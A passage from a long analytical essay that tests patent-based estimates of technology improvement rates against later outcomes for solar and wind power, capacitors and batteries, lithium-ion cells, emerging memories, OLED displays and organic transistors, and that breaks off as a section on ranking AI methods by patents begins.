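The last term, σ²/2, is needed because converting an average logarithm back into a rate would otherwise give the median of the likely rates, which is lower than their mean. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* does not define σ, but its meaning can be inferred from the published estimates. If σ² were the variance of the 30 domains around the fitted line, the term would be 0.18 for every domain. The published estimates imply about 0.19 for domains of average centrality and about 0.22 for the most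 and least central. This matches the variance of a prediction for an individual domain, which also includes uncertainty about the line itself and so grows towards the ends of the range. The choice makes little practical difference. For electronic computation, the most central domain, k is 1.02 with this variance and 0.98 with the simpler one.

### How accurate the estimates are

According to Triulzi and colleagues, centrality accounts for 64 percent of the variance in improvement rates. This figure is not directly comparable with the similar one for the earlier two-variable model, because the refitted line reaches about 64 percent for the logarithm of k. On this scale, 21 of the 30 estimates are within a factor of two of the measured rate. The worst estimate is for hybrid corn, at four times the measured rate.

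For a new domain, the 95 percent range runs from about a quarter of the estimate to three times it. For an estimate of 0.20, that is 0.05 to 0.58. Part of the scatter comes from errors in the measured rates, so the estimates may be closer to the true rates than this range suggests. Benson and Magee attributed about half of the variation that their own model did not explain to such errors.

A challenger's rate needs to be higher than the incumbent's. If the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, a challenger with an estimated k of 0.20 has a 79 percent chance of actually improving faster than an incumbent with an estimate of 0.10. With estimates of 0.35 and 0.10, the chance is 92 percent.

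The 30 domains include two groups of three that do similar jobs and share a metric, so we can make a small check on real competitors. The table also includes electronic computation.

| Domain | Metric | Measured k | Estimated k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitors | Energy per kilogram | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| Flywheels | Energy per kilogram | 0.090 | 0.118 |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 0.070 | 0.121 |
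| Fuel cells | Watts per dollar | 0.144 | 0.214 |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 0.095 | 0.161 |
| Wind turbines | Watts per dollar | 0.092 | 0.066 |
| Electronic computation | Computations per second | 0.330 | 1.020 |

The model ranks the power generation technologies correctly, although the measured rates for solar panels and wind turbines are almost equal. It reverses the order for energy storage, so anyone using it to choose between batteries and capacitors would have picked the technology that improved more slowly on this metric.

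The estimate might have been right on another metric, because an estimate from patents isn't tied to a particular one. The model learned from rates in many different units and gives each domain one number. The same patents therefore yield the same estimate whether a buyer cares about energy per kilogram or energy per dollar, even though the measured rates for the two can differ a lot.

The model is much better at separating the slow group of measured domains from the fast group. A centrality cutoff of 0.54, chosen with hindsight, puts 27 of the 30 domains in the right group. Among the nine domains with a centrality above 0.6, however, the correlation between centrality and k is about −0.1. Nine domains are too few to rule out a relationship, but they provide no support for using centrality to rank fast technologies against each other.

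### Rates for 1,757 domains

Once the equation needed only patents, the group could apply it much more widely. Singh, Triulzi and Magee automated the overlap method and sorted 97 percent of US patents into 1,757 domains. The range of 1.9 to 288.8 percent a year that ITIF reported came from their 2020 preprint, and the 2021 journal version has a lower maximum. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the slowest domain is mechanical skin treatment for hair removal and wrinkles, at 2 percent a year, and the fastest is "dynamic information exchange and support systems integrating multiple channels", at 216 percent.

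More than 80 percent of the domains have an estimated rate below 25 percent a year. The group estimates 42 percent for integrated chips, and the domains above that are mostly based on software and algorithms. Singh told MIT News that "technologies that improve faster win the market", and the researchers founded a company to sell forecasts to investors and managers. The extreme rates, which are the least reliable, are therefore likely to attract the most attention.

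None of the 30 domains used to fit the equation is software. Most are physical devices, and the closest to software is electronic computation, whose rate is based on the speed of computing hardware. It has the highest centrality of the 30, at 0.78, and the model overestimates its rate by a factor of three. Estimates for software depend on the high-centrality end of the fitted line, and this one nearby measurement suggests that they are too high.

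The fastest estimates also lie beyond the data. If 216 percent means k = 2.16, performance multiplies by 8.7 each year, and the refitted equation gives that rate at a centrality of 0.90. If it means an ordinary yearly gain of 216 percent, performance multiplies by 3.2, which corresponds to a centrality of 0.80, just outside the range of the data. The straight line fitted to the logarithms may not hold that far. The measured rates suggest that it bends, since 3D printing has the second-highest centrality but improved more slowly than optical telecommunications, semiconductor memory and several other less central domains.

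Software patents may also differ from the patents used to train the model. Companies can keep software secret, protect it by copyright or publish it freely, so patents may capture less of the progress in software than in engines or lamps. Comparing patents with shuffled networks and ranking them by year corrects for differences in age and citation habits, but it cannot account for inventions that nobody patented. The software estimates are also hard to check because few long performance records exist to compare them with.

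It is still plausible that software improves faster than most technologies. Nearly all of the measured domains that store, send or process information are in the fast group, and software would have to be very unlike them to improve as slowly as engines and milling machines. A high centrality is therefore reasonable evidence that a software domain improves quickly, but not that it improves by 216 percent a year or faster than another software domain. *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* uses centrality to make such comparisons between AI methods. A forecaster choosing between two of these methods would learn more from even a few years of performance figures on a shared metric.

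## Solar cells, wind turbines, capacitors and batteries

Magee's group published two comparisons of energy technologies that are now old enough to check. Koh and Magee compared storage devices using data up to 2005. *On improvement rates for renewable energy technologies* (Benson and Magee, 2014) compared how fast two pairs of technologies improved relative to cost. Solar cells improved by 9.0 percent a year and wind turbines by 2.9 percent, while capacitors improved by 21.1 percent and batteries by 3.1 percent. Benson and Magee warned that nobody could reliably project these trends without understanding their causes. They made no forecast, but their rates imply that solar cells would gain on wind turbines and capacitors would gain on batteries.

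### Solar against wind

*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), gives the average cost of new power plants worldwide. The table uses its figures, in 2025 dollars. The 2010 solar costs are calculated from the percentage falls it reports, and k is the average rate over the 15 years.

| | Solar, 2010 | Solar, 2025 | k | Onshore wind, 2010 | Onshore wind, 2025 | k |
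|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed cost, dollars per kilowatt | about 5,600 | 667 | 0.14 | 2,381 | 976 | 0.06 |
| Cost of electricity, dollars per megawatt-hour | about 410 | 44 | 0.15 | 114 | 33 | 0.08 |

In 2010 a kilowatt of solar capacity cost 2.3 times as much to build as a kilowatt of wind, and solar electricity cost 3.6 times as much, but solar was improving faster. With the 2014 rates, the overtaking formula predicts that solar would match wind on installed cost after 14 years, in 2024. IRENA (2025) put solar at $691 per kilowatt in 2024 and onshore wind at $1,041, so solar had probably drawn level some years earlier. Both technologies improved faster than their 2014 rates, and the gap between their rates widened in solar's favour.

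This success depends heavily on which wind rate a forecaster used. Triulzi and Magee's rates for watts per dollar are nearly equal (0.095 for solar and 0.092 for wind), and at those rates solar would have needed nearly three centuries to catch up. The same research group also published a different wind rate, which implied that solar would overtake wind quickly.

Installed cost also makes solar look too cheap compared with wind, because a kilowatt of solar capacity produces less electricity. On average, a new solar plant generates 16 percent of its rated power and a new onshore wind farm generates 36 percent, so solar electricity still costs a third more than wind electricity even though solar plants are cheaper to build.

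At the 2014 rates, solar electricity would become as cheap as wind electricity in 2031, so it is too early to judge those rates. Recent progress has been slower. Solar plants became about 6 percent cheaper to build in 2025, but their electricity cost the same as in 2024, mainly because borrowing became more expensive. Dardour and colleagues project that installed costs will fall by another 41 to 47 percent for solar by 2035 and by about 20 percent for wind, though they call these projections indicative rather than predictive. If electricity costs fell in proportion, solar would by then cost the same as wind or slightly less.

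The global average also conceals large differences between markets:

| Market, 2025 | Solar, dollars per megawatt-hour | Onshore wind, dollars per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| China | 36 | 27 |
| India | 35 | 43 |
| Brazil | 37 | 31 |
| United States | 62 | 40 |
| Germany | 65 | 52 |
| World without China | 55 | 51 |

Solar is already cheaper than wind in India, and across all countries outside China it is only 8 percent more expensive. China lowers the global average cost of wind power because it builds three-quarters of the world's new onshore capacity very cheaply.

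The choice of metric affects wind's rate of improvement much more than solar's. Between 2010 and 2025, larger rotors and taller towers helped raise the average output of new wind farms from 27 to 36 percent of their rated power. Watts per dollar doesn't measure this gain. Wind's installed cost fell by 59 percent, but the cost of its electricity fell by 71 percent. For solar, the two costs fell by almost the same amount, 88 and 89 percent.

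Neither metric accounts for when the electricity is available. At good sites, electricity from solar plants with enough batteries to supply power 95 percent of the time cost $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour in 2025, down from over $100 in 2020. Wind with batteries generally costs more, because the wind can stay low for several days. Solar's lead in round-the-clock power at good sites comes partly from progress in batteries, which solar's own improvement rate does not capture.

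Solar has overtaken wind most decisively in deployment. *The Renewable Energy Revolution*, a 2014 article from the technology think tank IEET, put solar's installed capacity at almost half of wind's, up from a tenth a few years earlier, and predicted that solar would overtake wind within four or five years. By the end of 2025, the world had 2,392 gigawatts of solar and 1,200 of onshore wind. Developers added 511 gigawatts of solar that year and 150 of onshore wind. If all the new solar performed like a typical large plant, it would generate about 50 percent more electricity than the new wind farms. Solar led these additions even though its electricity was still more expensive on average.

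### What production growth and subsidies contributed

Governments created much of the early demand for solar. Gregory Nemet, a professor of public affairs at the University of Wisconsin, commented in MIT News on a study of why solar became cheaper. He considered growth in demand the most important cause over the previous 15 years, and attributed that growth to policies in Japan, Germany, Spain, California and China. The conference abstract *Modeling Technology Innovation to Accelerate Clean Energy Development* adds that such policies lowered costs mainly through private research and economies of scale, and less through learning by doing.

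Subsidies' exact share of the credit is hard to determine because their effects compound. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Technology improvement and emissions reductions as mutually reinforcing efforts* (2015) describes a feedback loop in which growing deployment lowers costs, which opens further markets. A subsidy that starts this process can therefore affect costs long after it ends.

The contribution of production growth is easier to estimate. Dardour and colleagues find that each doubling of cumulative capacity reduced installed costs by 34 percent for solar and 25 percent for onshore wind. Expressed as powers, these reductions are 0.60 and 0.42, which correspond to r in k = r·g, with production in place of research. Onshore wind capacity grew 6.7-fold between 2010 and 2025, a rate of 0.127 a year.

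If solar capacity had grown only that fast, solar's k would have been 0.60 × 0.127, or about 0.076, instead of 0.14. The same calculation gives 0.053 for wind. Solar would then have needed about 36 years from 2010 to match wind on installed cost, compared with about ten at the actual average rates. By this estimate, the extra growth in production accounts for nearly half of solar's rate and most of its advantage over wind.

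This probably overstates the role of production, because a learning curve counts all progress as the result of production, including progress from laboratory discoveries and cheaper materials. The learning rates are also uncertain. Estimates for solar range from 15 percent per doubling in Brazil to 49 percent in Europe, although China has over 90 percent of the world's solar manufacturing capacity and supplies much of the equipment used elsewhere. Each estimate relates costs to the capacity installed in that region, which has little to do with how much experience the factories have.

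Some of the fall in prices came from smaller profit margins rather than better technology. Solar module prices dropped by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers expanded so much that competition pushed prices close to the cost of production. A price record doesn't show how much of a drop came from cheaper manufacturing and how much from smaller margins.

A global average can also fall because the place of construction changes. Between 2015 and 2025, the average installed cost of onshore wind fell at these rates:

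| Region | Rate of fall per year |
|---|---|
| World | 0.072 |
| China | 0.071 |
| Europe | 0.035 |
| United States | 0.029 |
| India | 0.028 |

The world average cost fell as fast as China's because a growing share of new wind farms were in China, where they cost least. In the United States and India, wind improved at almost exactly the 2.9 percent a year that Benson and Magee published in 2014. That rate was therefore useful to buyers in those two countries, but it predicted the world average poorly.

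### Capacitors against batteries

The hundredfold lead that batteries had over capacitors in 2005 applied to energy per litre as well as per kilogram. Koh and Magee found the opposite ranking for rates on all three of their metrics (the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals):

| Metric | Capacitors, per year | Batteries, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram | 14.8 ± 1.8% | 2.8 ± 0.4% |
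| Energy per litre | 21.5 ± 1.9% | 3.7 ± 0.4% |
| Energy per dollar | 18.3 ± 10.0% | 3.1 ± 1.3% |

At these rates, capacitors would catch up with batteries in about 2031 on energy per litre and 2043 on energy per kilogram. For the forecast to be on track, capacitors would have to store at least a third as much energy as batteries per litre, and a ninth as much per kilogram, by 2025.

The forecast already looks much weaker on cost, because battery costs have been falling faster. Dardour and colleagues put the installed cost of a large four-hour battery system at about $140 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, nearly 30 percent less than a year earlier and about 95 percent less than in 2010. The fall since 2010 gives k = 0.20. Benson and Magee's rate for capacitors was 0.211. If capacitors kept that rate and batteries kept their old rate of 0.031, capacitors would close a tenfold cost gap in 13 years.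 With batteries at 0.20, closing it would take about two centuries.

Capacitors have not overtaken batteries in large-scale storage either. Developers installed about 110 gigawatts of battery storage in 2025, over 40 percent more than in 2024, and about 94 percent of it used lithium iron phosphate, a type of lithium-ion battery. Technologies designed to store energy for longer added only 2 gigawatts. That market is mostly compressed air and flow batteries, which keep their energy in tanks of liquid. These figures cover cost and deployment, so they don't test the forecasts for energy per kilogram and per litre.

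Flywheels, which store energy in a spinning wheel, were much closer to batteries. In 2005 the best flywheel stored 117 watt-hours per kilogram, against 190 for the best battery, and the figure for flywheels was growing by 11.1 percent a year. If both technologies had kept improving at their existing rates, flywheels would have overtaken batteries on this measure in about 2011, yet lithium-ion batteries dominate new grid storage. Even a flywheel that stored more energy per kilogram might not have displaced them, because that measure doesn't show how much of the energy remains when someone needs it. Koh and Magee noted that flywheels served mainly for short-term storage, with the space shuttle as an exception because flywheels lose less energy in a vacuum.

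### Lithium-ion cells inside the battery domain

A forecaster who looked only at lithium-ion would have been much less surprised by the falling cost of batteries. In *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, Ziegler and Trancik (2021) gathered 25 cost and price series and combined the most reliable into a representative record. They found that the inflation-adjusted price of a cell per kilowatt-hour fell by 13 percent a year between 1992 and 2016, and by about 97 percent in total since lithium-ion cells went on sale in 1991.

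A price that falls by 13 percent a year gives k = 0.14 for energy per dollar, more than four times the rate for batteries as a whole. Both rates can be correct, because the difference comes mostly from comparing lithium-ion alone with the cheapest battery of any kind. Koh and Magee fitted their battery trend to the best value available at each date. Lead-acid still had the best value on this metric in 2005, so lithium-ion could become cheaper every year without affecting the trend. Their data gave them no reason to expect lithium-ion to overtake lead-acid on this metric.

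Treating all batteries as the incumbent and capacitors as the challenger hid a fast challenger among the batteries, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses a domain's rate to look for challengers. A separate curve for each design would have shown it, but the forecaster would still have had to decide which designs to take seriously. IEET's 2014 article cited lithium-ion's price history as encouraging but described flow batteries as the more likely choice for the grid.

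The estimated rate of improvement also depends on the period covered. Koh and Magee found that energy per kilogram in batteries improved by 2.8 percent a year from 1884 to 2005, while Triulzi and Magee later estimated about 7 percent on the same metric. Triulzi and Magee dropped data from before 1976 where they could, which gives lithium batteries more weight and probably explains much of the increase.

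| Technology | Metric | Period | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| All batteries | Energy per kilogram | 1884–2005 | 0.028 |
| All batteries | Energy per dollar | 1950–2005 | 0.031 |
| Lithium-ion cells | Energy per dollar | 1992–2016 | 0.14 |
| Lithium-ion cells | Energy per dollar, counting energy density | 1992–2016 | 0.19 |
| Large four-hour battery systems | Storage capacity per dollar | 2010–2025 | 0.20 |

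The fourth row shows the effect of a broader metric. Lithium-ion cells also became smaller for the energy they hold, and when Ziegler and Trancik included energy density, their estimate of the yearly fall in price increased from 13 to 17 percent. The higher figure is better for phones and electric cars, where a smaller battery is worth paying for. Size matters much less for a battery beside a power station, so 13 percent is more appropriate there. Ziegler and Trancik suggested that batteries designed for such sites might get cheaper faster, because engineers would no longer have to make them small and light. The fall in the cost of grid batteries is consistent with this, but it covers whole systems and a later period, so it does not show how much of the fall came from relaxing the limits on size and weight.

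Even for a single technology and metric, the estimated rate of improvement depends heavily on the choice of data. In Ziegler and Trancik's individual series, prices fell by between 4.8 and 23 percent a year. Some series covered only cylindrical cells, which were cheaper on average than other shapes, and some single-year prices came from academics who had bought a few cells at a high markup. In the study's preprint, Ziegler and Trancik (2020) extrapolated the price data that earlier researchers had used. Depending on the data set, cells would reach $75 per kilowatt-hour anywhere from 2009 to 2027.

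As with solar, growing production could account for much of lithium-ion's rate of improvement. The price fell by 20 percent with each doubling of the cumulative market, a power of 0.32. For k to be 0.14, the cumulative market must have grown at about 0.43 a year. The price also fell by 40 percent with each doubling of cumulative patent filings, a power of 0.74, which implies that cumulative filings grew at about 0.19 a year. Because sales and inventions were growing together, either relationship accounts for the whole fall on its own, and we can't tell from the price record how much each contributed.

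If production was the real cause of the improvement, lithium-ion's high rate depended on unusually fast growth in demand. If the cumulative market had grown at only 0.10 a year, with the same response to production, k would have been 0.032, almost the same as Koh and Magee's rate for batteries as a whole.

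## Technologies that improved before they were sold

Solar panels and lithium-ion cells became cheaper while sales and research were both growing, so we cannot separate the effects of the two from price records alone. The effect of research is easier to isolate in technologies with no sales. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost or performance improved significantly while nobody was producing them commercially.

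Two of the 13 technologies are displays, one using organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs) and the other quantum dots, which are crystals a few nanometres across. Two are solar cells, one made from organic compounds and the other from quantum dots. Two are transistors, one made from organic compounds and the other from carbon nanotubes. Four are computer memories: resistive, magnetic, phase-change and ferroelectric RAM. The other three are superconducting wire, superconducting logic circuits built from switches called Josephson junctions, and quantum computers.

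Improvement can be far faster in the laboratory than in commercial products. Funk and Magee put the growth of resistive RAM chip capacity at 272 percent a year up to 2013, or k = 1.31, twice the rate of the fastest domain in Magee's larger dataset. A low starting point helps, because a team whose first chip holds very little can multiply its capacity many times with techniques chipmakers already know.

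### How a technology improves without a factory

Funk and Magee identify three mechanisms of improvement, new materials, process changes, and smaller features, all of which come from deliberate research. A process change alters how engineers make a device, for example by depositing a film more evenly so that it has fewer defects. Funk revisited the 13 technologies in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2017. He credited new materials with most of the progress in the organic and quantum-dot devices and in quantum computers, and smaller features with most of the progress in resistive RAM and Josephson junctions.

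Kioxia's *World’s Highest Density 64Gbit MRAM with Novel Reading Technique* (2025) describes a laboratory magnetic RAM chip that holds 64 gigabits, sixteen times as much as a 4-gigabit chip it cites from 2017. Part of the gain came from smaller cells. Each cell in the older chip took up an area of 9F², where F is the width of the smallest feature. Each cell in the newer chip takes up 4F², so 2.25 times as many fit in the same space even if F stays the same. The rest of the gain must have come from smaller features or a larger chip.

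These cases are a problem for any theory in which production is the only cause of improvement. Wright's law, for example, implies that a technology nobody produces should not improve. The power law in research is consistent with these cases, because research can accumulate before anyone sells anything.

The same mechanisms can keep working after sales begin, and an analyst who fits a learning curve will then attribute their effects to production. Suppose research alone improves a product at k = 0.10, and cumulative production, growing at 0.30 a year, adds another 0.10. The analyst would relate all 0.20 of the improvement to production and get a power of 0.67, but the true power is 0.33. If a subsidy raised the growth of production to 0.60, the analyst would predict k = 0.40, but the actual rate would be 0.30. Funk and Magee say that further research is needed to measure how much each cause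 contributes in real technologies.

Commerce can also contribute to a technology that is not yet in commercial production. The last chip in the resistive RAM series, described in *A 130.7mm2 2-layer 32Gb ReRAM memory device in 24nm technology* (2013), had features 24 nanometres wide. By the end of that year flash memory, the incumbent, had reached 16 nanometres in production. The laboratory was probably using miniaturisation techniques that sales of other chips had paid for.

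### Where the thirteen stand

More than ten years later, one of the 13 is in wide use.

| Technology | Position | Where it is used, or last known state |
|---|---|---|
| OLED displays | Wide use | About half of new smartphone displays |
| Quantum-dot displays | Niche | Screens that combine quantum dots with OLEDs |
| Organic transistors | Niche | Flexible e-paper displays |
| Resistive RAM | Niche | Memory built into other chips |
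| Magnetic RAM | Niche | Memory built into other chips |
| Phase-change memory | Main product abandoned | Intel ended it in 2022; some use inside other chips |
| Ferroelectric RAM, high density | Laboratory | Test chips |
| Organic solar cells | Unclear | No billion-dollar start-up by 2017 |
| Quantum-dot solar cells | Unclear | No billion-dollar start-up by 2017 |
| Carbon nanotube transistors | Unclear | No billion-dollar start-up by 2017 |
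| Superconducting wire | Unclear | No billion-dollar start-up by 2017 |
| Josephson-junction logic | Unclear | No billion-dollar start-up by 2017 |
| Quantum computers | Unclear | No billion-dollar start-up by 2017 |

The evidence on the six unclear cases comes from Funk's survey of 143 private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars. He found none working on superconductors, quantum dots, quantum computers, or new kinds of chip, display or solar cell. The survey is too old to show where these technologies stand now, and it was a weak test even then because it covered only start-ups. OLED displays were already a multibillion-dollar business, but they were missing from the list because Samsung, not a start-up, made them.

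The entry for quantum-dot displays is also uncertain. UBI Research's *Samsung Display Wins “Korea Technology Award” for QD-OLED Innovation* concerns a hybrid of quantum dots and OLEDs, so it is weak evidence that quantum dots replaced the incumbent on their own.

The consultancy MKW Ventures (2024) reported that all the memory companies had worked extensively on high-density ferroelectric RAM since 2020, but none had turned it into a product. VLSI Symposium's *Technical Tip Sheet* (2025) describes a test chip that keeps its data for ten years and works at 125°C. Buyers need this information, and a capacity figure doesn't include it. The chip holds only 32 megabits, but its designers want it to replace the flash built into other chips, which doesn't need to hold as much as a separate memory chip.

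### OLED displays

OLEDs are the success on the list, but they were already being sold before Funk and Magee published. According to OLED-Info's *DisplaySearch sees a $11 billion OLED market in 2013*, sales of active-matrix OLED panels, the kind used in phones, came to $6.9 billion in 2012. One supplier and one customer, both part of Samsung, dominated the market, and according to the article it was too early to say whether OLEDs would become mainstream. Their later success is therefore little evidence of whether rates of improvement in the laboratory can be used to identify a winner before sales reveal it.

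Even from that position, OLED panels took 12 years to overtake liquid-crystal displays (LCDs) in phone shipments. DisplaySearch estimated that manufacturers shipped 134 million OLED phone panels in 2012 (Mertens, 2013, *OLED materials revenues will grow from $529 million in 2013*). In 2024 they shipped 784 million, compared with 761 million LCDs, according to Omdia's *OLED Display Shipments Surpass TFT LCD for the First Time*.

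Cost was the main obstacle to the adoption of OLED displays. In early 2013 a 55-inch OLED television panel cost $2,454 to make, almost seven times as much as an LCD. Laboratory measures such as light output per watt don't capture that difference in manufacturing cost. Omdia attributes OLED's recent gains in phones to Chinese manufacturers, who have sharply cut the price of flexible OLED panels since late 2022. Phone makers responded by putting them in mid-range models, and the flexible panels' share of the smartphone market rose from 28 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024. High cost can explain why the switch to OLED took so long, even without a slowdown in OLED research or a burst of progress in LCDs.

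OLEDs have also displaced LCDs less than the headline figure suggests. TrendForce's *Secondary and Repair Markets Provide Support* (2026) forecasts that OLEDs will make up only 41 percent of smartphone panels in 2026. This share is lower because it counts panels for repairs and second-hand phones, which are often LCDs. Omdia's *Flexible AMOLED Displays Power 57% of Global Smartphone Shipments* (2025) notes that LCDs still dominate new phones under $100 because they cost less. OLEDs have done less well in televisions. Counterpoint Research's *OLED panel shipments grow 4 percent YoY in Q4 2025* (2026) found that shipments of OLED television panels in that quarter were 3 percent lower than a year earlier, while Omdia found that total television shipments were flat.

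### Phase-change memory and its rivals

Computers use two main kinds of memory, DRAM and flash. DRAM is faster but more expensive, and it loses its contents when the power goes off, while flash retains them. The four new memories on Funk and Magee's list were expected to combine the permanence of flash with speeds closer to DRAM.

Resistive RAM gave the clearest false alarm. Its 32-gigabit chip of February 2013 had a quarter of the capacity of the 128-gigabit flash chip that Samsung planned to present a year later. Flash capacity then grew at about k = 0.19, judging by the one-terabit chip that Kioxia presented in 2025 in *Development of a 1Tb 3b/Cell BiCS FLASH™ generation10 product*. According to the overtaking formula, resistive RAM, at k = 1.31, should have passed flash in little more than a year. But the resistive chip that Electronics360's *Micron to Spotlight ReRAM at ISSCC* (2013)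 announced for February 2014 held only 16 gigabits.

Flash also kept improving. Its makers were running out of room to shrink cells on a flat surface, so they began to stack them vertically. Anyone who had backed a challenger on the assumption that flash would level off would have been disappointed, even if the challenger had kept improving.

Someone who had ignored the rates of improvement would have made a better forecast here. In *New NV Memories and its Applications*, Tsutsui, a Sony engineer who had written about the company's own resistive RAM, told a conference in June 2013 that the new memories were "still far inferior to NAND flash memory in density and scalability." He called them niche products, and his description still fits.

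Phase-change memory got much further. In 2015, Intel and Micron announced a version called 3D XPoint, which Intel sold as Optane. Intel never confirmed how it worked, but the storage news site Blocks and Files says it became obvious that it was phase-change memory. The companies had advertised it as 1,000 times faster than flash. In practice it was roughly ten times faster, taking 7 to 10 microseconds to read data, compared with 110 to 120 for a flash drive.

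Progress then slowed. The second generation of Optane had four memory layers instead of two, but its memory modules were only 19 percent faster at reading and 37 percent faster at writing, with no increase in capacity. Meanwhile, a faster standard connection sped up ordinary flash drives, and Samsung and Kioxia built special flash drives that came close to Optane's speed. Customers also had to change their software to use Optane modules as memory, and the modules worked only with Intel's server processors.

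Handy and Coughlin (2025), in *Is the World Ready for New Memories?*, attribute Optane's failure to a lack of scale. Its small chip size should have made it cheap, but a memory's relative cost depends on how many chips a company makes, and Intel never sold enough. They estimate that Intel lost more than $7 billion on Optane. Micron stopped making the chips in 2021. Intel ended the business the next year and wrote off another $559 million, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Intel kills off Optane memory, writes off $559 million inventory*.

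Low production volume can put a new technology at a large cost disadvantage. Suppose the cost of memory falls in proportion to cumulative production raised to the power −0.32, the exponent Ziegler and Trancik found for lithium-ion cells. A new memory with a hundredth of the incumbent's cumulative production would then cost about 4.4 times as much, even if the two would cost the same at equal production. Research can improve a technology before anyone sells it, but it may not lower the cost enough for sales to grow quickly.

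Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Emerging Memory Takes the Embedded Route* attributes Optane's failure to economics, not performance. I think performance also contributed. Buyers will pay several times more for memory that is a thousand times faster, but far fewer will do so when it is only ten times faster and flash is catching up. So all three explanations apply to phase-change memory: its own progress slowed, flash improved, and measures of capacity and speed didn't include the costs that decided the outcome.

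All of this can happen while laboratory progress continues. Magnetic RAM grew from 4 to 64 gigabits between 2017 and 2025, which gives k = 0.35, well above the rate for flash. But the best magnetic chip still held only a sixteenth as much as Kioxia's flash chip from the same year. At those rates, magnetic RAM would need about 18 years to catch up on capacity.

Resistive and magnetic RAM found a niche in large part because chipmakers can't build the usual embedded flash into their most advanced chips. Some have switched to the newer memories instead. Bertolazzi (2024) presented figures from the analysts Yole Group showing that new memories were in about 1 percent of microcontrollers with features of 28 nanometres or less in 2023. Yole expected that share to reach 9 percent by 2029.

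### Organic transistors

Researchers judge organic transistors mainly by mobility, which measures how easily charge moves through the material. Higher mobility lets a transistor of a given size carry more current. Nobody measures it directly in these devices. Researchers usually infer it from the standard equation for a transistor whose current has levelled off:

I = (W·C / 2L) · μ · (V − V₀)²

I is the current, μ is the mobility, W and L are the channel's width and length, and C is the insulating layer's capacitance per unit area. V is the voltage on the gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on, and V₀ is the gate voltage at which the transistor starts to conduct. A plot of the square root of the current against V should be a straight line, and the mobility is proportional to the square of its slope.

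The equation holds only if current enters and leaves the channel freely. In a real device, the metal contacts resist it. If that resistance drops sharply as the gate voltage rises, the current climbs more steeply than the material alone would make it. A slope three times too steep makes the calculated mobility nine times too high.

Bittle, Basham and colleagues (2016) noticed in *Mobility overestimation due to gated contacts in organic field-effect transistors* that recent devices with reported mobilities above 40 did not fit the equation and turned on abruptly. They built transistors from crystals of rubrene, an organic compound, to reproduce this behavior, and used impedance measurements to separate the contacts' resistance from the channel's. They concluded that the contacts were inflating the mobility estimates. The review *Organic Field-Effect Transistors* had already warned about overestimates,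 and *Recent structural evolution of lactam- and imide-functionalized polymers* calls the result a "mobility hype".

Contacts can also make mobility look too low. *Recent Efforts in Understanding and Improving the Nonideal Behaviors* gives an example where correcting for this raised the estimate from 0.11 to 0.26. An analyst who keeps only the best figure from each year will tend to pick the overestimates, so the two errors don't cancel. If the overestimates get larger over time, the fitted rate will be too high as well. Magee's group also fits its rates to records, so the same thing could happen in any domain where the measurements are this uncertain.

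The eventual product succeeded for other reasons. FlexEnable, a company in Cambridge, England, says that its organic transistors entered mass production in 2024 after two decades of development. They went into the Ledger Stax, a cryptocurrency wallet with an e-paper screen that bends through 180 degrees. The company claims that no other organic transistor is in mass production (Clarke, *FlexEnable achieves organic curved display win*). The display maker DKE says that organic transistors are three times as rugged as the amorphous silicon in conventional e-paper (Mertens, 2026, *DKE starts producing E Ink displays on OTFT backplanes*).

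Buyers were paying for toughness and a bendable screen, which mobility records don't measure. This best explains why so much reported progress led to so small a market. The true rate of improvement in the laboratory may also have slowed, but it is hard to tell because so many of the records are unreliable. I see no sign that amorphous silicon had to improve faster to keep its place in the market.

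### How often a fast rate led to displacement

Of the seven technologies whose position is reasonably clear, one has displaced an incumbent, and only in new smartphones. That is 14 percent, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from under 1 percent to 58 percent. The share would be higher if any of the six whose position is unclear has since displaced its incumbent.

The cases aren't independent either. The four memories were competing for much the same market, so at most one or two could have won it. Counting them as four separate failures is fair for an investor who had to choose one of the four, but it exaggerates how badly the signal performed for someone asking whether flash would face a serious rival.

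A low success rate is also normal for laboratory discoveries. Ball (2015), in *From academic discovery to industrial applications*, writes that most promising leads in materials science never reach the market, for reasons that include lack of funding, technical problems, excessive cost and consumer indifference. For a rough comparison, Funk (2017) found market sizes for 33 of the breakthroughs that *MIT Technology Review* predicted between 2001 and 2005. Four had sales above $10 billion, and 14 had sales below $100 million. The magazine did not choose them for their improvement rates, yet the share that became large businesses, about one in eight, is close to the share on Funk and Magee's list. The two measures of success are too different, and the numbers too small, to conclude that choosing by improvement rate made no difference.

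The 13 cases show that a technology can improve quickly without commercial production, and that fast improvement does not guarantee a large market. They cannot show whether fast improvement raises the chance of success, because Funk and Magee did not follow a comparable group of slow improvers. Suppose one in seven fast laboratory technologies displaces an incumbent. If only one in 70 slow ones does, the rate of improvement is a very useful signal, even though most fast technologies fail. If one in seven slow ones does too, the rate is useless as a signal.

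This list probably favours survivors less than Magee's larger dataset does, because most of its technologies had not yet succeeded or failed when Funk and Magee chose them. Some may still succeed. Funk points out that solar cells have spread only recently, well over a century after the discovery of the photovoltaic effect.

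## A patent-based ranking of AI methods

Memory chips and organic transistors had performance records, though some were unreliable, but most AI methods have no common metric. One program may be more accurate than another but slower, harder to understand and more expensive to run, and its accuracy depends on the test data. In *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, published in 2024, Reza Rezazadegan, Mahdi Sharifzadeh and Christopher Magee instead estimated improvement rates from patents. They argued that a forecaster who knows a technology's improvement rate, k, can avoid "being deceived by the current observed state of affairs" among competing technologies. Their patent data end in September 2020, so the ranking can now be compared with six years of later events.

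### How they sorted the patents

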